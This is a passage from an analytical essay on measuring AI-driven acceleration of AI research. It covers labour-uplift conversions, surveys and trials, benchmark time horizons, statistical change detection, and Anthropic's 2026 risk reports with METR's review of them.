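| Anthropic: double the expected rate without AI | Only as an estimate, which later data can't confirm directly |
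| Anthropic: automation is a plausible cause | Yes, because proof isn't necessary |
| Anthropic: further acceleration seems likely | Yes, as a forecast |
| OpenAI (2025): superhuman research-scientist agent | Yes, if somebody has built a good test |
| OpenAI (2025): a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | No, by definition |
| Google DeepMind (2025): progress has substantially accelerated | No |
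| Google DeepMind (2025): full automation of a research team | Yes, if somebody has built a good test |

### From doubled progress to labour uplift

Judging these thresholds from evidence about researchers' productivity requires converting productivity gains into a speedup in overall progress. Cotra estimates, in two steps, that doubling overall progress takes a labour uplift of roughly 4 to 9.

The first step is to account for compute, because AI help for researchers speeds up only the algorithms. If compute supplies a share *s* of baseline progress and keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve (2 − *s*) / (1 − *s*) times as fast as before. That is 3 times as fast if compute supplies half, as in Anthropic's example, and 2.5 times if it supplies a third. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the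 size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step concerns experiments, which also need compute. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on several inputs:

*research output = (experiment compute)^γ × (labour)^(1 − γ)*

Cotra treats the two inputs as equally important, so γ is one half and research output grows as the square root of labour. Squaring the 2 to 3 from the first step gives the range of 4 to 9.

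Kwa reaches a lower figure, about 3.5, mainly because Kwa's calculation doubles research output, while Cotra's doubles overall progress with no extra growth in compute. Kwa also gives labour a slightly larger exponent, 0.55, but this explains little of the difference. With that exponent, a threefold speedup in algorithms still requires a labour uplift of about 7.4. Anthropic's definition concerns overall progress, so it fits Cotra's version better.

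Cotra's calculation also depends on how easily labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula in which a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures this. Cobb–Douglas is the middle case, σ = 1. A higher σ means that extra thinking can more easily make up for missing experiments. With equal weights and fixed compute, a threefold speedup in algorithms requires these labour uplifts:

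- about 6 if σ is 2
- 9 if σ is 1
- about 14 if σ is 0.8
- no uplift is large enough if σ is 0.5, because research output can then never more than double

If labour and compute substituted for each other as poorly as in the last case, faster researchers alone could not have doubled overall progress, and anyone who observed a doubling would have to attribute it to another cause.

The higher figure of about 10 for today also assumes that the human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so AI must make up for easy discoveries running out faster. Cotra means the tenfold uplift literally as speed, as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day in the outside world. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done per hour as one.

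An error in estimating labour uplift can change whether the threshold is judged to have been met. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, with compute supplying half of baseline progress, a labour uplift of 12 makes overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. If staff have overestimated their uplift by a factor of two, the true uplift is 6 and overall progress is about 1.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold.

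### What arrives when

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of AI research automation and its effects. They treat capability tests and randomised comparisons of people with and without AI as leading indicators of whether AI could automate research. Staff surveys, researchers' use of their time and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions show how far automation has gone in practice. Other metrics cover the organisation's researcher headcount, how it divides its compute, the share of its research spending that goes to capital rather than labour, and its lists of what AI systems have permission to do.

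Capability tests and surveys are the easiest of these for companies to start with, and randomised comparisons take much more effort. Outsiders can estimate headcount and compute use from public sources. Governments could confidentially collect more sensitive figures, such as the capital share, and publish industry totals.

Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly. A rising capital share, for instance, could mean that AI is replacing researchers or only that the company bought a lot of chips. Most of the metrics are also hard to use for dating a rate milestone, because they measure how much of the work AI does rather than how fast AI is improving.

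The main kinds of evidence differ in how soon a company can have them:

| Evidence | When a company can have it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Within days | Labour uplift as staff perceive it |
| Usage, spending and code output | Continuously, from its own logs | Research activity |
| Task success | Within weeks, once someone has graded the work | What AI can do on real tasks |
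| Controlled trials | After months | Actual productivity on the tasks in the trial |
| Benchmark trends | After several model releases | The rate of progress in model capabilities |

Outsiders get all of it later, if at all.

### Surveys and the trials that check them

Staff surveys produce figures quickly, but the figures vary widely. According to Kwa, the median respondent in Anthropic's March 2026 survey reported four times their former output, while people in a METR survey of engineers and researchers reported around twice. The surveys covered different people using different models, so the figures don't necessarily contradict each other, though both could be wrong.

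METR's early 2025 trial is the best evidence for doubting such answers. METR recruited open-source developers and randomly assigned each of their tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with AI tools, which is no longer a problem at Anthropic, and the trial used models from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet era. The slowdown is therefore out of date, but the finding that people can be wrong even about the direction of the effect is still relevant because later surveys rely on the same kind of self-assessment.

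METR found that it could no longer properly repeat the trial with better models, because developers so strongly preferred to work with AI. If developers hold back the tasks for which they most want AI's help, the trial covers only their other tasks and understates the effect. A randomised trial is the most convincing way to measure labour uplift, but it became impractical as the uplift grew.

One substitute is to study what agents did in ordinary work. In February 2026, METR published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff using Anthropic's coding agent in *Notes*, its collection of less polished research. The analysis didn't require anyone to work without AI, but METR intended it only to set an upper bound on the productivity gain.

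### Usage, spending and code

A company can see from its logs almost immediately how much its researchers use AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

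OpenAI cautioned in an earlier instalment from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that overall progress would probably not keep pace with activity figures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

Kwa's July analysis of Anthropic's code estimates labour uplift from coding activity. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, up from 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb–Douglas model gives a labour uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

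The uplift barely changes if code and other research work are harder or easier to substitute for each other, and it is between 2.7 and 3 in both cases. If they are hard to substitute, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so eight times the code means that AI made coding more than 20 times as fast and freed many hours for other work. If they are easy to substitute, researchers will have moved most of their time into coding, so AI made it only about five times as fast.

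The bigger uncertainty is what the extra code is worth. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. Correcting for a value in the middle of that range lowers Kwa's uplift estimate to about 2. People also use AI to produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of a project's dependencies, and some enjoy producing it. Kwa settles on about 2.5, although others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

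An uplift of 2.5 is large, but under Cotra's conversion it makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Code output can therefore be an early sign of important change even when overall progress is still far from doubling. Kwa's figure also excludes any help with the other half of a researcher's job, and the survey answers suggest that this help is considerable.

### Success on real tasks

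OpenAI also grades the work it hands to agents. In September it announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a state milestone, and OpenAI could declare it in the month it had set as its deadline.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

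By October, the agents were completing an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely among these tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Since a project's slowest parts limit its pace, rapid gains in monitoring may do little to speed up the whole project.

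These success rates are better evidence than surveys because somebody checks the work. But they are a poor measure of how fast agents improve, because the tasks change too. OpenAI reports that researchers are giving agents increasingly complex work, which could hold the success rate down even while the agents improve quickly. A company that sorts its tasks by length removes only part of this problem.

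### Benchmark trends and why they are getting harder to use

Benchmark trends come closest to measuring the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which the thresholds refer to. They take time to establish because a trend requires results from several models.

In a November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. To measure a horizon that long, an evaluator needs many tasks that would take a skilled person days, and a credible estimate of how long each would take. As models improve, evaluators need longer tasks, which are more expensive to prepare.

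METR also tested models on work that a computer can't grade. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models directly on tasks with checkable answers, so models may improve faster at those than at tasks that need judgement, such as choosing a research direction.

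A change of pace is harder to date when models outgrow the tasks used to measure them. Evaluators then have to add harder tasks, and a bend in the trend at that point could come from the models or from the new tasks. Because models outgrow each set sooner when progress is faster, evaluators have to add tasks most often during the acceleration they are trying to date.

### Naam's objection

A more basic worry is that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about AI on their own internal work. The time horizon here is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

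The benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers choosing tidy tasks with clear answers, while real work is messy.

METR would accept much of this. It has published a note on the limitations of time horizons, and in March 2026 it found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular benchmark's tests. So a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can give a model any 27-hour job.

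The size of Naam's ratios is less convincing, because an 80% standard is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. Suppose 15% of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible or too poorly described to complete. An agent must then complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. Naam lists impossible tasks among the criticisms of the argument.

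This problem is smaller with a 50% standard. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, so their 50% horizon at work is probably two or three hours. METR's highest figure, 27 hours, is then about ten times too long for real work. This is a rough comparison between different models, but it suggests that the gap is real and much smaller than 33-fold.

A constant gap would hardly matter for a rate milestone, because benchmark horizons that were always ten times too long would still double whenever the real ones did. Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more. It rests on OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. If that continued, the pace of progress on benchmarks could double with a much smaller speedup in useful ability. But four months is a short period, the measure is again the sensitive 80%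 one, and the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled between March and October.

The best reply is therefore that Naam has shown that benchmarks are a bad guide to how long a job AI can do alone, but not yet that they are a bad guide to changes in pace. A failure to track pace would matter for Anthropic's threshold, because METR's published estimate of Anthropic's acceleration relies on the AECI, an index made from benchmarks. Naam could not test this on Anthropic because the company has not released internal data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic could show whether its internal work is speeding up along with the index by publishing quarterly success rates on a fixed sample of its researchers' real tasks.

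## How long it takes to detect a change of pace

A strong result from one model may be luck, so anyone watching an index of AI capabilities has to wait for more models before declaring a change of pace. Statisticians call this problem *sequential change detection* and have worked out how long the wait has to be.

### Evidence and alarms

As in the Markov-switching model of recessions, each new data point multiplies the odds of a change by how many times more likely that point is after a change than before it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running total, and an alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen level, *h*. An *h* of 6.9 means odds of 1,000 to 1, because 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000.

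A lower alarm level gives a faster alarm after a real change and more false alarms when nothing has happened. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, treats this trade-off as its fundamental problem. (The half a percentage point in the Sahm rule is also an alarm level.)

The standard procedure is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It updates a total, *W*, with every data point:

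*new W = old W + log(likelihood of the point after a change ÷ likelihood before it), or 0 if that is negative*

The alarm sounds when *W* reaches *h*. Without the floor at zero, years of ordinary data would push the total far below zero, and after a real change it would have to climb all the way back before it could reach *h*. The floor also removes the need to guess the date of the change in advance. The last time *W* left zero estimates the event date, and the date of the alarm is the earliest declaration date.

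Suppose a machine fills bags with an average of 500 grams of flour, with a standard deviation of 10 grams. Then a valve slips and the average rises to 510. With these numbers, each bag adds (weight − 505) / 10 to the total, so a 512-gram bag adds 0.7 and a 498-gram bag subtracts 0.7. The average bag subtracts 0.5 before the fault and adds 0.5 after it. If *h* is 6.9, the alarm sounds about 14 bags after the valve slips.

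In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out the price of avoiding false alarms. Lorden considered every rule that goes at least γ data points, on average, before a false alarm, and judged each by its expected delay in the worst case. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) reviews the result: CUSUM with *h* = log γ keeps false alarms that rare, and when γ is large no rule does appreciably better. The delay is then roughly

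*delay = log γ / (average evidence per data point after the change)*

The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the time allowed between false alarms. In the flour example, the delay is about 14 bags if one false alarm is allowed per thousand bags, and it only doubles, to about 28, if false alarms are made a thousand times rarer, at one per million.

Lorden's worst case is pessimistic because it assumes that the data just before the change were as misleading as possible. Even so, the result implies that if a company's critics and defenders agree about the data and how often they can tolerate a false alarm, they need more informative data to detect a change much sooner, because a cleverer statistic won't help much.

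### When the slope changes

A change of pace is harder to detect than the faulty valve, which adds the same 10 grams to every bag. The first model after the change is barely above the old trend, and the gap grows slowly.

Suppose the old trend is known exactly and progress speeds up by *D* points a year. Developers release *m* models a year at even intervals, and scores scatter around the trend by *s* points (again one standard deviation). A model released *t* years after the change will be *Dt* points above the old trend on average. The average evidence from one model is half the square of its surplus measured in units of *s*, which is (*Dt*)² / (2*s*²). Adding this up over all the models in the first *T* years gives approximately

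*evidence = m D² T³ / (6 s²)*

Setting the evidence equal to the alarm level *h* and solving for *T* gives the time to detection:

*T = (6 s² h / (m D²))^(1/3)*

Suppose scores scatter by 4 points (*s* = 4), eight models appear a year (*m* = 8), and the alarm is set at odds of 1,000 to 1 (*h* = 6.9). If the old pace was 15 points a year, close to the recent trend in the ECI, a doubling (*D* = 15) takes about 9 months to detect. A 30% speedup (*D* = 4.5) takes about 19 months. The labour uplift that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code would speed up overall progress by about 30%.

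The evidence for the doubling builds up like this:

| Model | Months since the change | Average surplus over old trend | Total evidence | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5 | 1.9 points | 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 2nd | 3 | 3.8 points | 0.5 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 5.6 points | 1.5 | 5 to 1 |
| 4th | 6 | 7.5 points | 3.3 | 27 to 1 |
| 5th | 7.5 | 9.4 points | 6.0 | 420 to 1 |
| 6th | 9 | 11.3 points | 10.0 | 22,000 to 1 |

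There is almost no evidence of a change for the first three months. Evidence then builds quickly, so a strict standard of proof adds little delay. Accepting odds of 20 to 1 would raise the alarm only about two months sooner for the doubling and about five months sooner for the 30% speedup. Most of the lag comes from the size of the change and the noise in the scores, whereas in recession dating much of it comes from the committee's wish to be almost certain.

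Halving the scatter shortens the wait to detect a change of pace by 37%, while doubling the number of models shortens it by 21%. A company that tests its unreleased models has more data points than the public, and has them earlier, but testing more often does not by itself shorten the wait much.

### An uncertain baseline and an unknown date

The calculation assumed that the old trend was known, but in practice it has to be estimated from past models. Any error in the estimated slope produces a gap that grows as the line is extended forward, just as the surplus from a real speedup does. If the old trend is estimated from *L* years of equally noisy data, the same algebra raises the detection time from *T*, the time for a known trend, to *T L* / (*L* − *T*).

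| Old trend | Rise of 15 points a year | Rise of 4.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 9 months | 19 months |
| Estimated from four years of scores | 10 months | 32 months |
| Estimated from two years of scores | 13 months | 8 years |

With less than about 19 months of earlier scores, the smaller speedup would never reach the alarm level. This is a realistic worry because the ECI's current trend began only in September 2024. Using older data may not help if the pace was different then.

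Detecting a break also takes longer when its date is unknown. An analyst who tests hundreds of possible dates is more likely to find an apparent break by chance, and so needs stronger evidence. Even when a break seems fairly clear, its date can remain uncertain. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the 90% interval for the date of the break in its index ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

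The scatter of 4 points, on the other hand, may be too high. Epoch AI lists 13 models that set a new ECI record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. They arrived at about 7.5 a year and lie only about 1.2 points from the fitted line. With those values and a known baseline, a doubling of the pace would be detectable in about 4 months and a 30% speedup in about 9.

But 1.2 points understates the uncertainty. The line was fitted to those same 13 models, and a list of record-setters leaves out every model that fell short of the record. Neighbouring models also share benchmarks, so misjudging one benchmark's difficulty can move several scores in the same direction and distort the trend without adding visible scatter. Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record-setting model, which allows for more of this uncertainty, was almost 10 points wide by the start of December 2026.

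The noise can also grow during an acceleration, because a benchmark becomes less informative once models answer nearly every question correctly. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a toy calculation, though it warns against taking its curves too seriously. A score of 50% on one hard mathematics benchmark determines a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4. If the error on a whole index grew that much, detection would take three times as long.

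### A jump or a lasting change

A surplus over the old trend can also come from a one-off jump. For example, a better training method might make every later model 6 points stronger, after which progress continues at the old pace. The table compares this with a pace that has risen by 15 points a year.

| Months after the change | Surplus from a one-off jump | Surplus from a faster pace |
|---|---|---|
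| 3 | 6 points | 3.8 points |
| 6 | 6 points | 7.5 points |
| 9 | 6 points | 11.3 points |
| 12 | 6 points | 15 points |
| 18 | 6 points | 22.5 points |

After a jump, new models stay a constant distance above the old trend line, whereas after a change of pace they keep pulling away from it. The two predictions cross around the fifth month. At six months they differ by 1.5 points, which is far too little to detect if single scores scatter by 4. After a year they differ by 9 points, so the later models are the ones that can distinguish the two explanations.

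A model far above the trend is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting change than it looks, because a large enough one-time jump would explain it equally well. If the jump could have been any size, evidence for a lasting change builds up only a quarter as fast as in the formula above, so detection takes about 1.6 times as long. With a known baseline, detection takes about 14 months for the doubling and about two and a half years for the 30% speedup.

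Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November 2026, when an extension of Epoch AI's trend would have given about 168. Either a doubling of the pace in June or a one-off jump would have produced this surplus of about 6 points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that the score was above trend but called it "just one data point".

Both things can happen together, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found for reasoning models. The pace can also rise for a year and then fall back. Afterwards the scores run parallel to the old trend but higher, so the episode looks like a slow jump. In the discussion under *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, one reader suggested that something like this had happened to the time horizons at which models succeed 80% of the time. Their growth seemed to have sped up while developers scaled up reinforcement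 learning (training by trial and reward), then returned to its earlier rate after OpenAI's o3. Another participant wanted to see estimates for that February's models and the next generation before calling it a trend.

The distinction between a jump and a change of pace blurs if AI speeds up research by making discoveries more frequent. Progress would then consist of jumps, and a faster pace would mean less time between them. Detecting the change would require seeing several jumps and knowing roughly how often they used to occur.

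### When the past scores change

Evaluators recalculate old scores, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. A recalculation can change the apparent pace even when no new model has been released.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved the tests to new software. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. These revisions raised the estimated number of doublings between the two models from four to almost six.

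These were the two largest changes, but the overall trend moved as well. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. That makes the pace about a quarter faster, nearly as large as the 30% speedup that takes 19 months to detect in the example above. The new figure was still within the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

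*METR Time Horizons* presented the update as showing much faster progress, comparing the familiar doubling time of seven months with a new one of about three and a half. Most of that difference came from looking only at recent models. METR's old method had already given a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, and the update reduced this to 89.

Five weeks later METR corrected a mistake in the other direction. METR finds a model's horizon by fitting a curve of success rate against task length, and its method had included a penalty that made all the curves too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

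The same analysis shows how much the estimates depend on defensible choices of method. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed at very short tasks, and these failures made its fitted curve shallower. When METR replaced the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, the curve became steeper and the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private would have reduced the estimate to about 7 hours. Other reasonable curves lower the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which is equivalent to about 80 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

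Such choices most affect the estimates for the newest models, because few tasks are hard enough to measure those models' abilities precisely. They therefore change the slope at the end of the trend, where an acceleration would appear. METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices.

ECI scores also change, because Epoch AI re-estimates all of them as new benchmark results come in. This can reverse the order of models with close scores. In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In the data from September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, by 153.3 to 153.1.

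In early November 2026 Epoch AI also replaced the statistical method behind the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as the reason. The new method produces a range of plausible values for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can give the probability that one model is more capable than another, which the old method couldn't. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, or roughly a month of progress at the recent pace. The revision was small but came within days of Fable 5.2's release, so part of that model's 6-point surplus over the older trend line could come from the new calculation.

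The new method has its own weakness in how it handles perfect scores. It assumes that a model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the calculation therefore can't use a perfect score and treats it as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a steep curve, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to only about 22. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that this choice affects the index. The strongest models have the most near-perfect scores, so the end of the trend is again the most sensitive part.

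Statisticians revise economic data in a similar way, and one revision erased Britain's supposed recession of 2011–12. But they often revise a GDP figure because they have more information about the same quarter, whereas METR and Epoch AI also change how they measure AI capabilities.

After a revision of this kind, analysts should compare the old and new pace using a single version of the index, and check that the previous version would also have triggered the alarm. METR has published the data for both versions of its time horizons, so anyone can do this.

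Such precautions don't answer the deeper objection that equal distances on an index needn't mean equal amounts of progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the ECI to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 isn't really the same size as the gap between 115 and 130. If a scale is stretched towards the top, steady progress looks like acceleration, and adding more models only makes the false acceleration look more certain. The essay suggests that the 2024 speedup in both the ECI and time horizons could come from a measurement flaw they share, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that progress sped up. One check is to look for the same change in something with a natural unit, such as effective compute or success rates on a fixed set of real tasks.

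## Two accelerations that were recognised after they began

AI progress has sped up at least twice since the start of 2024, first across the leading companies that year and then at Anthropic from late 2025. A few people suspected each change early, but published estimates of its size took 20 months to appear in the first case and about 13 in the second. Little depended on the date of the first acceleration, but the second was relevant to whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy.

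### The speedup of 2024

In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. It dated the change to April 2024. In its newsletter, Epoch AI put the growth at about 8 points a year before that month and about 15 after it. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, that began in October 2024.

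The earlier slope is less reliable than the later one. Epoch AI estimated it by extending the index back to December 2021, and warned that scores from before 2023 were very uncertain. If the true early pace was 10 points a year, the speedup was 50% rather than 90%.

Counting from April 2024, the lag was 20 months, most of which was probably spent waiting for data. With the noise assumed in the previous section's main example, a rise from 8 to 15 points a year takes about 14 months to detect. The analysis included Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025, so the last steps before publication can't have taken long. A provisional declaration was possible sooner. When METR first published its time horizons, in March 2025, it noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported this.

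A line with one bend will fit a noisy series at least as well as a straight line, so finding the best place for a bend doesn't show that there was one. In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a more careful test, with eight candidate curves and four measures of capability. The measures included the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale (where steady doubling appears as a straight line), and a combination of mathematics benchmarks ranging from school competition problems to research-level questions. Three of the four measures showed an acceleration. This is good evidence that the speedup was real, although the measures aren't independent because they cover many of the same models.

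Epoch AI's more recent trend line starts later, in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models* (models that work through a problem at length before answering). After that, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's original 90% interval for the break ended in August, so the new date falls just outside it. Counting from September, the lag in recognising the acceleration was 15 months.

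The two dates are compatible if reasoning models brought a jump as well as a faster pace. A fitted line that can bend but not jump has to bend early to reach the higher scores. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a jump of only 3 points in September would move the bend about five months earlier, to April. The April date could therefore be a side effect of using a curve that can't jump. September also makes more sense if reasoning models caused the speedup, because they had not come out by April.

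The NBER's dating committee has not changed the date of a turning point since it was created in 1978, whereas the date of this break moved by five months in less than a year. The change did no harm because no company or government had tied any obligations to the date.

### What people could tell in early 2026

METR later compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress in the 19 months before that. Anyone judging the company's pace in the winter of 2025–26 had only a few months of data from the new trend.

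In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed this part of the report and found the evidence too weak to support the conclusion. The staff survey had weaknesses, and Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. The more serious criticism was that Anthropic's argument did not cover the possibility of AI greatly accelerating AI research before it could fully automate it. Full automation is a state milestone, and a company that looks only for that can overlook a change in its rate of progress.

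METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do the research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating one. Neither is strong evidence of whether research inside Anthropic had sped up, which outsiders might never hear about. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic was therefore already watching for a speedup in February.

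The first striking data point came in April, with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of eight of its leading models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, equivalent to about five months of progress. But Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about 1 point above it, well within the error. Some outside analysts suspected that Mythos belonged to a new class of larger models. If so, the jump could be a one-off, and later models might return to the old pace.

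Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged it too early to tell and treated Mythos as a single data point. Todd also looked at the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This growth would have sped up even if OpenAI and Anthropic had each kept to their old rates, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI only three- to fourfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising. An index that follows the best model from any company can mislead in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

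Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that AI was yet speeding up research very much. In *My picture of the present in AI*, from shortly before the Mythos announcement, Greenblatt estimated that AI had made research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast by the spring. By the conversion used earlier, even making all research work 1.6 times as fast would speed up overall progress by only about 13%.

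Anthropic's staff survey suggested a much larger effect. The answers varied widely, but their geometric mean (an average suited to multiples) was about four times. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt replied that the tools would then have to be as useful as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely, but would have expected powerful AI much sooner if it were true.

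METR's later findings suggest that these doubts went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Still, the caution was reasonable at the time, because one model stood far above the trend, the next fell back to it, and the most alarming number came from a survey.

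By June, Anthropic had publicly argued, in *When AI builds itself*, that models were improving at an increasing rate and that AI was already speeding up the company's work. Its main example was the eightfold rise in code output, which measures activity rather than progress in the models.

### The August Risk Report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) highlighted Anthropic's statements that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its production systems and that AI had made its research significantly faster. Anthropic did not yet believe the research was twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

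Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. In the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger noted that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored close to the maximum.

The private version of the report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which saw this version, calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR thought readers would have learned more if Anthropic had said the pace had roughly doubled.

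METR's criticism is fair. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of a central estimate below 2, but it suggests a clear gap when the estimate was only just below. No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. An *expected* doubling also counts under the policy, and a company at 1.97 with better models on the way has some reason to expect one. The best argument for having waited is the company's belief that the estimate was probably too high.

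In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complained that a lag that would have seemed fine a year earlier now seemed long. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic had several times conceded an objection without changing its conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the group of trustees that elects most of Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

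METR had begun its own investigation two days before the report came out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also had scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa reports that they did not try those models themselves or ask to.

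METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and halfway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

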